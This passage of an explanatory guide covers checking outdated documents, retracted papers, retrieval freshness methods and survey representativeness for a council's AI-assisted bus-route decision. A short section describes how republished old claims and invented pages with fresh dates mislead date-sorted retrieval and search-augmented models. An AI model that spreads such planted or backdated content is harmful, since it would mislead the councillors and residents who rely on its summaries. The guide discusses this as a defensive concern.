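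The study does show that models decline fewer questions when they have documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 per cent of questions without documents and 52 per cent with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100 to 18.6 per cent. The HoH results are the ones to use for a figure on outdated documents.

### When memory and documents disagree

Organisations give a model documents partly because the documents are usually newer than its training data. When a document is newer, the model should follow it. But an old document can contradict something newer that the model learned in training, and then following the document produces an outdated answer.

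*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five older sets of test questions whose official answers were partly out of date. One set still gives China as the most populous country, although the answer is now India. The team searched the web for current answers, then compared the answers of eight models released in 2023 and 2024 with both the official answers and the current ones.

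One of the sets, BoolQ, pairs each yes/no question with a supporting passage. Without the passages, Qwen 2.5 7B matched the current answers 2.67 percentage points more often than the old ones. With the passages, it matched the old answers 12.22 points more often than the current ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the passages drew the model towards obsolete facts, and cite earlier research in which models relied on the context more than on memory.

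This evidence is weaker than it appears. The team counted 64 per cent of the time-sensitive answers in BoolQ as having changed since 2019. That seems too high for yes/no questions, since even random answers would differ from the old ones only about half the time. Some of the answers the team treated as current may have been wrong. If so, the passages may sometimes have helped the model find an old answer that was still correct.

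HoH does not settle the question either, because the models it tested could rarely give the current answer without documents. Llama 70B answered only 9 per cent of the questions correctly that way. The outdated passages mostly replaced responses such as "I don't know" rather than correct answers.

The evidence suggests models tend to follow the document, but it comes from fairly small models that are about two years old or more. It would be unwise to rely on a model's newer training data to correct an old file, and the council's assistant probably has none about the health centre anyway.

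### Retracted research

Unlike an old timetable, a retracted paper may never have been correct, but it is outdated because its standing has changed. The journal's retraction notice does not alter PDFs downloaded earlier or what a model has already learned from the paper. Retraction does not always mean that the findings are false. A commentator in The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* says that a paper retracted for plagiarism may still contain valid information.

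Chatbots have used retracted papers without saying so. *AI misuse of retracted literature* reports a test with 93 questions, each based on a retracted paper about stem cells. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek based one. DeepSeek may have failed to find the papers rather than been more cautious about using them, since ChatGPT was the best of the three at identifying the paper behind a question.

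The problem was less frequent in a medical imaging test in which GPT-4o answered questions based on 21 retracted papers. It referred to retracted work in five cases and advised caution in three, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The same report describes a study in which researchers asked GPT-4o mini to assess the quality of 217 retracted or low-quality papers, and none of its responses mentioned a retraction or any other concern. Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at the University of Sheffield, told Retraction Watch that ChatGPT had classified some retracted papers as high quality (*AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*).

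Asking a model directly whether a paper has been retracted does not help much. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted papers. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly classified 82 per cent of the papers as not retracted, compared with 84 per cent for Gemma 3 27B and 88 per cent for DeepSeek R1 72B. Even when a model correctly identified a retraction, it often gave the wrong reason.

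Among 34,070 papers that had not been retracted, Thelwall found only 28 false claims of retraction when he supplied titles and abstracts, and 55 when he supplied full texts. A retraction claim generated from a model's memory is therefore worth following up. An answer that a paper has not been retracted offers almost no reassurance, and perhaps even less for obscure papers, whose retractions attract less attention than those in Thelwall's sample.

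## Checking whether data is still current

Language models often fail to notice that a document is out of date, so somebody has to check before the decision. Checking every statement in the files would take too long. It is quicker to start from the decision and work back to the few facts it depends on:

1. List the claims the decision depends on. For the bus route, these might be the number of passengers, the yearly cost and whether another bus stops nearby.
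2. Find the date on which each claim was true.
3. Ask how fast that kind of fact changes. A street name can last a century and a fuel price a week.
4. Look for a later version, such as a new edition, a correction or a decision that replaces the document.
5. Confirm the critical claims at the live source, meaning whoever maintains the fact. A claim is critical if the decision might change were it wrong.

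Step 4 cannot replace step 5, because the latest version of a document can still be outdated. Nobody issued a new ridership report when the health centre opened, so a search for one would find nothing.

An assistant with web search can help with the last two steps, but a person should open the source. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 144 questions about fast-changing facts. The best, GPT-5.4, answered 48.6 per cent correctly from memory and 70.1 per cent with search. In most of the errors traced for the two best systems, the system had found the evidence it needed but still answered wrongly, often because it followed a page that contradicted that evidence.

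The team also found mistakes in the official answers to its questions. In 76 per cent of these cases, the answer had changed since someone recorded it. An officer who confirms a fact should therefore note when they did so, since the confirmation can also go out of date.

### Which date counts

A document has several dates, which can be years apart. The table gives invented dates for the council's ridership report. The council will vote in October 2026.

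| Date | What it records | Ridership report |
|---|---|---|
| Event | When someone observed the facts | October 2024, when staff counted passengers |
| Publication | When the document came out | January 2025 |
| Last edit | When anyone last changed the file | May 2026, when an officer added the new council logo |
| Indexing | When the search system took in its copy | June 2026, when the council moved its files to a new server |

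Only the event date shows which period the passenger figures describe. Software more often has the other three dates, because it can read them from the file or its own records. The methods tested in *When Old Facts Return* (2026) include one that sorts documents by when the system took them in. That method would treat the ridership report as four months old, although its figures are two years old.

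A new logo, a corrected spelling or a move to another server can give old content a recent date. Some publishers also reissue old news under a new date to attract readers. These dates have some effect on models' answers. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates of outdated and correct pages without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points.

An edit can also be genuine but cover only one paragraph. If an officer had updated only the fares in the ridership report in May 2026, the passenger counts would still be out of date. Step 2 therefore requires the date of each claim. If the text gives only "last autumn", the officer should work out the year and write it beside the claim.

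### How long a fact is likely to hold

Search engines keep copies of web pages and have to decide how often to refresh them. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, give a simple model of this problem that also works for an organisation's records. It assumes that each record changes at random, at an average rate of λ times a year. The probability that a record is still correct t years after a refresh is then e^(−λt). If staff refresh every record once every I years, the average share that is correct over time is

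(1 − e^(−λI)) / (λI).

Suppose 20 per cent of records change within a year. Then e^(−λ) = 0.8, so λ ≈ 0.223. With a yearly refresh, I = 1 and the average is 0.2 / 0.223, or about 90 per cent. With a quarterly refresh, I = 0.25 and the average is about 97 per cent. Accuracy falls below these averages late in each cycle, and just before a yearly refresh only 80 per cent of the records are correct.

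The probability that a single fact still holds stays at or above 95 per cent for about 84 days (setting e^(−0.223t) equal to 0.95 gives t ≈ 0.23 years).

| Share that changes within a year | Average correct, yearly refresh | Average correct, quarterly refresh | Time a fact stays at least 95% likely to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 99% | 1 year |
| 20% | 90% | 97% | 84 days |
| 50% | 72% | 92% | 27 days |
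| 80% | 50% | 82% | 12 days |

A decision usually depends on several facts. If it depends on ten, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60 per cent.

An organisation can estimate λ from its own files by checking a sample of last year's records against the live source. If 20 out of 100 have changed, the second row applies, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate.

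A regular schedule keeps more records correct than equally frequent updates at random times. If staff refresh records at random, the average share correct is 1 / (1 + λI). At λ = 0.223 and an average of one refresh a year, that is 82 per cent, compared with 90 per cent on a fixed yearly schedule.

Cho and Garcia-Molina show that refreshing records in proportion to how often they change keeps fewer of them current than refreshing them all equally often. In their example, one item changes nine times a day and another once a day, and there is time for only one refresh. Refreshing the fast item keeps it correct for an expected extra 1/36 of a day, because it soon changes again, compared with 1/4 of a day for the slow one. For a collection of 100 million web pages, each refreshed once a month on average, they estimated that 12 per cent would be current under the proportional schedule, 57 per cent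 under equal treatment and 62 per cent under the best possible schedule.

This result treats all records as equally important and measures how current they are on average over time, but a council needs certain facts to be correct on the day of the vote. The council can leave the fast-changing facts out of the regular schedule and look them up just before the papers go out.

The model fitted the web of its time fairly well. Cho and Garcia-Molina visited about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites every day from February to June 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely followed the pattern the model predicts. But a page can change without any fact on it changing, so the test is weak evidence of how fast a council's records go out of date.

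### Changes that follow a calendar

Many of the facts that public bodies use, such as laws, timetables, budgets, benefit rates and terms of office, tend to change on dates announced in advance rather than at random. If a law changes on 1 April, the old rule is certain to apply until the end of 31 March and not after, but the formula would give nearly the same probability that it applies on 31 March as on 1 April.

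Cho and Garcia-Molina acknowledge that their model may not fit pages updated at regular intervals. They accept this because a search engine with hundreds of millions of pages cannot easily identify those pages. An organisation with thirty important facts can identify which ones change at regular intervals. Step 3 is to find the next date of change for each of those facts and record it as an expiry date.

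The formula is also of little use when changes come in batches. One new timetable can make the passenger counts for every stop outdated on the same day. Over the long run, an average of 90 per cent of the counts might still be current, but on the day of the vote either all of them would be or none would.

### Retrieval that uses dates

A retrieval system can use dates when it chooses passages, which leaves fewer outdated ones for staff to catch. The simplest method is a filter that removes everything dated after a chosen day. This suits a question such as what the council's policy was in July 2022, but it does not help with a question about the present, because all the old versions pass the filter.

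*DeFuzzRAG* (Chen, Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a filter that selects passages by the period they are about. A small language model converts the time in the question to a range of years, then estimates a range for each passage, even from vague wording such as "the late 70s". The software discards passages whose range does not overlap with the question's. The team reports that this raised the hit rate, the share of questions for which the search found the right passage, by 15.7 per cent. The filter is designed to err towards keeping passages. For a question about the Cold War before 1975, it kept a passage comparing Cold War alliances with Napoleonic ones because the model had given that passage the range 1799 to 1991.

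Validity intervals are more exact. For each fact, the system stores a start date and, once the fact has changed, an end date. It then returns the fact that held on the day in question. Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, does this for many facts, such as which football club a player belonged to and when. Old facts stay available for questions about the past. The method depends on someone entering the end date promptly, and it suits single facts better than long reports.

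Recency weighting needs only a date for each document. The system adds a bonus for newness to the score that measures how well the document matches the question. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, uses

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × 0.5^(age / h),

where α sets the weight of similarity, age is in days and h is the half-life, the number of days after which the bonus halves. His default settings are α = 0.7 and h = 14. A document published today with a similarity of 0.6 then scores 0.42 + 0.30 = 0.72. One that is four weeks old, with a similarity of 0.8, scores 0.56 + 0.075 = 0.635. The newer document ranks higher although it matches the question less well.

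Grofsky tested the formula on 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities, using five queries, such as one for the latest buffer overflow problems. Ranking by similarity alone never put the newest relevant record in the top ten. The default settings put it there for two of the five queries, and a heavier weight on newness (α = 0.3) put it there for three. But the share of top-ten results that were on topic fell from 84 per cent with similarity alone to 76 per cent with the default settings and 68 per cent with the heavier weight.

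Sorting the 50 most similar records by date succeeded for only one query, because the newest relevant record was usually not among the 50. A system that considers dates only after a narrow first search may therefore miss the current version. The default settings also did not carry over to a large set of computer logon records, where they never found the newest relevant entry. A half-life of three days and a heavier weight on newness always found it. Five queries are too few for precise figures, but the results show that an organisation would have to tune the formula on its own documents.

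In a much larger test, *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 19 rerankers on 7,316 questions about facts that had changed. Each question came with one correct passage and 50 others, mostly from older versions of Wikipedia articles or from parts of the current article that did not answer the question. Every passage carried its date. When any of them put a wrong passage above the right one, the wrong passage was outdated in 84 to 98 per cent of cases.

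The team then compared ways of making one of the best rerankers use the dates. They measured the results by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. With one correct passage per question, ranking that passage first scores 100, second 50 and third 33, and mean average precision is the average of these scores over all questions.

| Method | Facts that change | Facts that stay the same |
|---|---|---|
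| Reranker alone | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| TempRALM, which adds a score for recency | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| MRAG, which scores meaning and time in separate modules | 78.4 | 59.2 |
| Instruction tuned for changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |

The tuned instruction is a written description of how the reranker should judge passages. A program repeatedly rewrote it in response to ranking errors. The instruction did as well as the other methods on changing facts and only slightly worsened results on stable ones, so a reranker need not give newer passages a fixed bonus. However, the passages for stable facts had random dates, which probably exaggerates the damage from TempRALM. In a real collection, newer documents might be slightly better on average even for such facts.

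### What a preference for new documents costs

TempRALM's drop from 60.9 to 40.3 shows how newer documents push older sources down the list even when the older ones are still sound. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar problem in HoH, where penalising older documents removed many current answers along with the outdated ones. For the council, a careful engineering survey of a bridge on the route might rank below last week's news story about the bridge. An organisation could exempt such documents from the penalty, or apply recency weighting only to questions about things that change.

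A preference for new documents also gives influence to whoever published last. Without adding hidden text or false statements, an opponent of the bus route could reissue a five-year-old survey with this month's date, and a system that sorts by date would put it ahead of the council's figures.

Hu and colleagues tested this kind of influence by giving models the correct evidence together with misleading pages. They varied only the kind of misleading page, keeping the number roughly constant. The figures are the percentage of answers that were correct.

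| Pages added to the correct evidence | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| Outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| Outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| As above, plus republished old claims and invented ones | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| The same pages, with web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

Outdated pages alone did modest harm. Pages on a slightly different question were often newer than the correct evidence, so a model could mistake them for updates. For example, a 2026 page might correctly name Taylor Swift as the artist with the most Grammys for Album of the Year. But if the question covers all winners, including sound engineers, this newer page gives the wrong answer.

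The republished and invented claims did much more damage, especially once the models could no longer see the suspicious web addresses the team had given the pages. These pages are artificial, so real misinformation may be easier or harder to recognise.

Reranking by relevance and date did not help consistently. It lowered GPT-5.4-mini's score in all four settings with misleading pages and Qwen's in three. Having the model first judge whether each page was relevant and reliable worked better against republished and invented claims when addresses were visible, raising the scores from 43.1 to 57.6 and 59.0. But the same method lowered the score of a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 34.8 to 19.8, so an organisation should test such a filter with its own model before relying on it.

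### The council's ridership report

In the council's case, suppose the bus company introduced a new timetable in September 2025 and the health centre opened two months later, both after the passenger count and the report. The officer lists three claims from the files and applies the check to each.

| Claim | True as of | What changes it | Later version | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bus carries 11 passengers on average | October 2024 | The timetable and new destinations | None | Ask the bus company for ticket data |
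| The route costs £180,000 a year | April 2024 | Renewal of the contract | New contract, April 2026 | Use the cost in the new contract |
| Another bus stops within 400 metres | January 2025 | The timetable | New timetable, September 2025 | Check the bus company's current timetable |

The formula would be misleading for the first claim, because the officer already knows about two changes that affect passenger numbers. The old count describes the service before those changes, so an average rate of change is irrelevant. At a 20 per cent chance of change per year, the formula would give a two-year-old figure a 64 per cent chance of still being correct.

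Adding the new timetable to the assistant's context without replacing the old passenger count could make matters worse. Under the old timetable, 24 buses a day carried 11 people each, or 264 in total. The new one has 12 buses a day. An assistant with both documents might multiply 12 by 11 and report 132 passengers. If 192 people still travel, an average of 16 per bus, the summary would leave out almost a third of them, even though the 12 and the 11 each match their source document.

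The officer should ask for ticket data from after the health centre opened, preferably covering a full year or the same month as the old count, since travel varies with the season. The officer should also ask whether the data include free passes, which many of the centre's patients may use. The period the data cover should appear in the text of the new file, because a date in the file's properties may not reach the model.

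The old report should then come out of the assistant's context, unless councillors want to compare the route before and after the changes. If the bus company cannot supply the data before the vote, the summary should say that the only passenger count dates from October 2024, before the new timetable and the health centre. Councillors can then decide whether to vote using that count or wait for a new one.

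## Measuring which people are missing from the data

The council could learn from new ticket data how many people ride the bus, but not whether the 4,000 people who answered the consultation resemble those riders. To find that out, the officer has to compare the respondents, group by group, with the people the decision affects.

### Representative of whom?

The word "representative", which also appears in EU rules on the input to some AI systems, describes how data relate to a population, so the officer has to define that population before counting anyone. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) uses "intended use population" for the people an AI health product is meant to serve. For the bus route, the equivalent is everyone the cut would affect.

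The choice of comparison population can change the result. Suppose 12 per cent of respondents are over 65. That is far too few if the council compares them with riders, 30 per cent of whom are over 65, but nearly right if it compares them with everyone who lives near the stops, of whom perhaps 15 per cent are over 65. An officer who chose the population after seeing the responses could pick whichever made the consultation look better.

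Even "riders" needs a definition, because staff who count passengers on the bus will meet a daily commuter far more often than someone who travels once a month, and so will measure shares of trips rather than of people. They also miss anyone who would use the bus but cannot. Alderman and colleagues describe a similar mistake in an algorithm that estimated how much care patients needed from how much the health system had spent on them. Black patients had historically received too few resources, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Ticket data could likewise show few wheelchair users because they cannot get to the stops.

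The officer then has to choose which groups to compare. The useful groups are those the decision might affect differently, such as older people, disabled people, people without a car and people who work at night. Below, the affected population is the 10,000 people who used the route in the past year, which includes all 4,000 respondents.

### The representation ratio and weighting

The representation ratio is a group's share of the input divided by its share of the people the decision affects. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. For riders over 65, the ratio is 12 / 30 = 0.4, so their share of the responses is less than half their share of the people affected.

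A low ratio affects the result only if the group's views differ from everyone else's. Suppose 80 per cent of the older respondents and 40 per cent of the others oppose the cut. The council can correct for age by weighting each response by 1 divided by its group's ratio.

| | Over 65 | 65 and under | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of riders | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Responses | 480 (12%) | 3,520 (88%) | 4,000 |
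| Representation ratio | 0.4 | 1.26 | |
| Weight of each response | 2.5 | 0.80 | |
| Responses opposing the cut | 384 | 1,408 | 1,792 (44.8%) |
| The same, weighted | 960 | 1,120 | 2,080 (52%) |

Weighting the responses raises the share opposed to the cut from a minority to a majority. An assistant that summarised the raw responses could accurately report that most respondents did not oppose the cut, and councillors might assume the same was true of most riders.

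The 30 per cent figure needs to be current too. If it came from the October 2024 passenger count, it predates the health centre. If older people now make up 40 per cent of riders, their ratio is 0.3 and weighted opposition is 56 per cent.

Weighting has a cost, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. The usual measure of this cost comes from the statistician Leslie Kish, whose 1965 formula is the most common one according to PracTools' *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, a guide to a statistics package. It gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted responses that would provide the same precision:

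n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the council, the weights add up to 4,000 and their squares to about 5,227, so the effective sample size is 16,000,000 / 5,227, or about 3,060. In a random sample, that loss would widen the margin of error only from 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points. The loss grows quickly as fewer people from a group respond. If only 40 respondents were over 65, each would need a weight of 30, and the effective sample size would be about 420.

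Weighting cannot restore a group with no respondents, because its ratio is 0 and the formula for its weight divides by zero. The council ran its consultation only online, so it has almost no responses from riders who do not use the internet. Suppose none of them responded, they make up a fifth of riders, and 52 per cent of everyone else oppose the cut. Opposition among all riders could then be anywhere from 42 per cent, if none of the missing fifth oppose the cut, to 62 per cent, if all of them do. Councillors would learn more from that range than from a single weighted figure.

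Weighting by age does not solve this problem. It makes each older person who responded online stand for older people who did not respond, including those who are offline. If the offline group depends more on the bus, the weighted figure will still be too low.

### Why more responses may not help

A council worried about missing people might try to collect more responses. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why this can disappoint. He proves that the difference between the average in the data and the average in the whole population is always the product of three numbers:

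error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

- **Data quality (ρ):** the correlation between a person's view and whether that person is in the data. It is zero if people with every view are equally likely to respond.
- **Data quantity (f):** the share of the population in the data. The square root falls to zero when everyone has responded.
- **Difficulty (σ):** the standard deviation of the views in the population. If everyone agreed, it would be zero and one response would be enough.

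If true opposition among the 10,000 riders is 52 per cent, the raw figure of 44.8 per cent is 7.2 points too low. With f = 0.4, the square root is 1.22, and σ is 0.50, so ρ must be about −0.12. The minus sign means that opponents of the cut were less likely to respond. A random sample of 48 riders would typically be off by about 7 points, so for this question the 4,000 responses are no more accurate than that small sample.

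If another 4,000 riders responded and the correlation stayed the same, the error would shrink to 2.9 points. The council would then have heard from 80 per cent of all riders, but it would still find that a minority, 49.1 per cent, opposed the cut.

Random selection works because it keeps ρ close to zero. Meng compares it to tasting soup. If the pot is well stirred, one spoonful is enough, whatever the size of the pot. If it isn't, a bigger spoon helps much less. For his main example, the 2016 American presidential election, he estimates from a large survey of voters that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it was only about −0.005. He calculates that a correlation of that size would make the answers of 2.3 million people, or 1 per cent of eligible voters, no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

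Calculating ρ requires the true answer, which the council does not have, so the formula is more useful for planning than for correcting a result. It suggests surveying a few hundred randomly chosen riders, with repeated attempts to reach those who don't reply, before spending money on thousands more online responses. People can decline a random survey too, so ρ would not be exactly zero. The council could use that survey to estimate how many riders oppose the cut, and the 4,000 responses to learn why.

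### The vaccine surveys

The best evidence that a large sample does not make up for bias comes from the United States in 2021, when several organisations surveyed adults on whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also counted the doses given, so researchers had a good estimate of the true rate, which is rare for a survey. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (*Nature*), Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three online surveys with the CDC figures from January to May.

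| | Delphi–Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios–Ipsos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size | 250,000 a week | 75,000 every two weeks | 1,000 per wave |
| Who could take part | Active Facebook users | Households with a known email address or mobile number, about 81% of those on the address list | A panel recruited by post, with tablets and internet access for members who lacked them |
| Weighted by education and race | No | Yes | Yes |
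| Error in May 2021 | 17 points too high | 14 points too high | 4.2 points too high |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its margins of error included the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's margins were too narrow to see on a graph, but its estimates were wrong. In April, its 250,000 weekly responses estimated the national rate no more accurately than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have. The CDC's count may have been slightly wrong, but even if it was off by 5 per cent, the Facebook estimate would still be at least 14 points too high.

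Missing groups explain part of the error. Even after weighting, the share of people without a college degree in the Facebook survey was nearly 20 percentage points too low, and Black and Asian adults had about half their proper share (a representation ratio of roughly 0.5). People without a degree were less likely to report a vaccination, so having too few of them raised the estimated vaccination rate. But the Census Bureau's survey did weight by education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high. Its respondents must have differed from other people in some way the weights did not capture, and Bradley and colleagues suggest political allegiance as one possibility. For the council, a correct age balance therefore does not prove that the responses are representative.

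The Facebook survey's operators, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), defended it in *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an earlier version of the study. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argue that it was meant to detect changes and compare places, which requires many responses and can tolerate a steady bias. By early May, its ranking of the states correlated well with the CDC's (about 0.8). They calculate that, by the summer, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states as accurately. They also point out that Meng's formula assumes truthful answers, so if people wrongly report having had a vaccine, the formula counts the error as a bias in who responded.

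Their defence is reasonable for rankings, but the survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Bradley and colleagues add that the survey's team had published national estimates of vaccination despite the survey's stated purpose. Similarly, the council's 4,000 responses might show which stops people worry about most if the same kinds of people are missing at every stop, but they cannot show what proportion of all riders oppose the cut.

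A comparison in India had a similar result. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, the international version of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, had an average error of 37 per cent. A designed survey with a median of 2,700 responses had an average error of 14 per cent. That is still large, so good design reduces the error but does not guarantee an accurate result.

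### Searching for missing combinations

Checking one trait at a time can fail to show that people with several of those traits are missing. The consultation might include plenty of older people, disabled people and night-shift workers, but almost nobody who is all three. Such a person may depend on the first bus of the morning and be unable to walk to another stop.

*Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* (Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish, 2018) describes a way to find these gaps. A pattern specifies values for some or all of the traits, such as "over 65 and disabled", and leaves any others open. Its coverage is the number of records that match it. A pattern is uncovered if its coverage is below a chosen threshold. The table applies a threshold of 30 to invented figures for the council.

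| Pattern | Matching responses | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Over 65 | 480 | Yes |
| Disabled | 440 | Yes |
| Works nights | 341 | Yes |
| Over 65 and disabled | 120 | Yes |
| Over 65 and works nights | 40 | Yes |
| Disabled and works nights | 44 | Yes |
| Over 65, disabled and works nights | 3 | No |

Every individual trait and every pair of traits is covered, and the only gap is the pattern in the last row. It is a maximal uncovered pattern because removing any one of its traits produces a covered pattern.

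Reporting only maximal patterns keeps the list short. In a small example from the paper, five records each list three yes/no traits, and no record has the first trait. Nine patterns are uncovered, but eight are narrower versions of "has the first trait", so the program reports only the broader pattern.

Adding a trait to a pattern can never increase the number of matches, so every narrower version of an uncovered pattern is also uncovered. The fastest of the team's three programs uses this fact to save time. It adds traits until it finds an uncovered pattern, then removes traits until it reaches a maximal one. It can then skip every broader and narrower version of that pattern. The number of patterns grows exponentially with the number of traits, but all three programs finished in under two minutes on a million records with 17 traits. The council has only three traits to check, so it can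 use a spreadsheet.

Asudeh and colleagues tested the method on records of 6,889 people from COMPAS, a system that American courts use to predict reoffending. With a threshold of 10, each value of sex, age, race and marital status was covered on its own, but the program found 65 maximal uncovered patterns, 19 of which combined only two traits. The records included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had reoffended several times, so a model trained on the data might predict the same for other widowed Hispanic people.

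To measure the effect of these gaps, the team trained a simple model to predict reoffending and tested it on 20 Hispanic women. With no Hispanic women in the training data, the model was right less than half the time for this group, although its overall accuracy was 76 per cent. As the team added up to 80 Hispanic women to the training data, the model's results for the group improved and its overall accuracy stayed the same. A test on 20 people gives only a rough measure, and the council is not training a model. But the experiment shows that a model can do much worse for a small group than its overall accuracy suggests.

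A threshold of around 30 is a statistical rule of thumb, and some groups are too small to reach it. If only eight of the 10,000 riders are over 65, disabled and work nights, and three of them responded, their representation ratio is close to 1, but three answers are too few to generalise from. It would make more sense to speak to the other five than to treat the shortfall as a statistical problem.

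Someone who knows the subject also has to decide which gaps matter, because some combinations of traits do not exist and others make no difference to the decision. For the gaps that matter, Asudeh and colleagues' software looks for a small set of additional records that would fill several at once. A council cannot select residents by their combination of traits, but it can choose where to survey them. An officer with paper forms on the first bus of the morning might reach night workers, disabled passengers and people without internet access in one trip.

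The program can search only recorded traits. If the consultation form did not ask about working hours, no pattern can include them. Alderman and colleagues note that recorded data can also hide a group, for example when its members are placed under "other" or "unknown", or removed because they do not fit the available categories. The officer should therefore find out how the categories were made before relying on the counts.

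### What the documentation should reveal

An organisation that uses data somebody else collected often depends on the collector to disclose who is missing. A datasheet is a document that accompanies a dataset and describes where the data came from, how they were collected, whom they cover and their known faults.

The most detailed guidance for health data comes from STANDING Together, the international project that Alderman and colleagues report. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients, doctors and data scientists, and 194 took part in the first round of voting on the drafts. The project produced 29 recommendations, 18 for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them. Documentation should state when information is unavailable, and the project treats missing information about a dataset's limits as itself a limitation. It intends the recommendations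 to prompt questions rather than serve as a checklist.

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 24,065 datasets that were on Hugging Face, a website where developers share data and models, as of March 2023. Only 30.9 per cent had a non-empty dataset card, the site's version of a datasheet. Those datasets accounted for 95 per cent of downloads, so popular datasets usually had some documentation.

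However, a completed card may contain little about who is missing. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86 per cent had all five recommended sections filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent of those with no downloads. But the section on social impact, bias and other limitations made up only 2.1 per cent of the text in the top 100 cards. Even a short entry can be useful. For example, one card's statement that women are fewer than half of the speakers in most of the dataset's languages is enough to warn a user to check further.

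Two smaller studies had similar findings. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) sampled 321 dataset cards and found that only 18 per cent identified the people or organisations behind the source data, and only 9 per cent had even partial content on bias and limitations. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared four websites and found that very few datasets had more than half of the information it looked for. All these figures describe data for building AI models, so a council's own files may be better or worse documented, and practice on the websites may have changed since.

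The council can write a short datasheet for its consultation. It should record who could respond and how, when the consultation ran, which groups had low representation ratios, and that riders without internet access could not take part. The officer should give the datasheet to the assistant along with the responses, because the responses don't show who is missing. Councillors should also receive the datasheet directly, since a summary can omit caveats as well as viewpoints.

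### The privacy objection

All these measurements require personal information. The council needs to know respondents' ages to weight the responses, and it also needs to know about their disabilities and working hours to search for missing combinations. Critics can fairly object that nobody should have to disclose a disability to comment on a bus route, and that the council might leak the information or use it for something else. Intrusive questions might also put people off responding, which would make the gaps worse.

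Some gaps are visible without any personal data. The officer can see from the consultation plan alone that people without internet access could not respond. The languages of the form, its opening dates and the places where the council advertised it can reveal other gaps.

The council could also collect the traits on a separate, anonymous form. It could then calculate representation ratios and look for missing combinations, but it could not weight the opinions, because it would not know which ones came from older people.

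Another option is to divide the information between two organisations, as *Leveraging 13 million responses to the U.S. COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* describes for the Facebook survey. Carnegie Mellon University collected the answers and sent Facebook only the study identifiers of people who completed it. Facebook calculated a weight for each person from demographic data it already held, and never received the answers. The bus company might do something similar for holders of free passes, whose ages it may already know.

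This arrangement reduces the risk but does not remove it. Facebook still learned who had taken part, and a weight can reveal a trait. The council's example has only two weights, so anyone who saw a weight of 2.5 would know the person was over 65. The method also depends on what the second organisation knows, and Facebook's weights did not correct for education or race.

If a survey leaves out a question about some characteristic, any imbalance in that characteristic remains, but nobody can measure it. According to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), the preprint of the vaccine study, American census agencies are not allowed to ask about party preference. There may be good reasons for that rule, but it prevented the Census Bureau from checking one of the most likely explanations for its error.

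Asking residents about their age or disability would be better than having the assistant guess from the wording of their responses. The guesses could be wrong, residents would not know about them, and the council would still hold sensitive claims about named people.

The council can reasonably ask about a few traits that might change the decision and for which it has figures for all riders. It should make the questions optional and count "prefer not to say" as a separate group, since the people who choose it may differ from the rest. When it publishes the results, it should give the size of small groups only as "fewer than ten", because neighbours might recognise, for example, the three people who are over 65, disabled and work nights.

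## Finding viewpoints missing from sources and summaries

Even if the council heard from every group of riders in the right proportion, the summary could still leave out what some of them said. Weighting the respondents corrects the share for and against the cut, but it doesn't restore reasons that the summary omitted. If the officer also asks the assistant to search the web for evidence of what happens when a town loses a bus route, a viewpoint can disappear at four stages before it reaches the councillors.

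| Stage | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody writes it down | Riders without internet access never see the online form | Interview some of them and look for reasons that no response contains |
| The search does not reach it | A study of a similar cut exists only in Welsh | Repeat the search in other languages and with another search engine |
| The search ranks it too low | The study is result 60, and the assistant reads five | Search once for each side and compare the results |
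| The model leaves it out | Thirty residents mention hospital visits, and the summary does not | Pick individual responses and look for their main point in the summary |

### Reasons that nobody has written down

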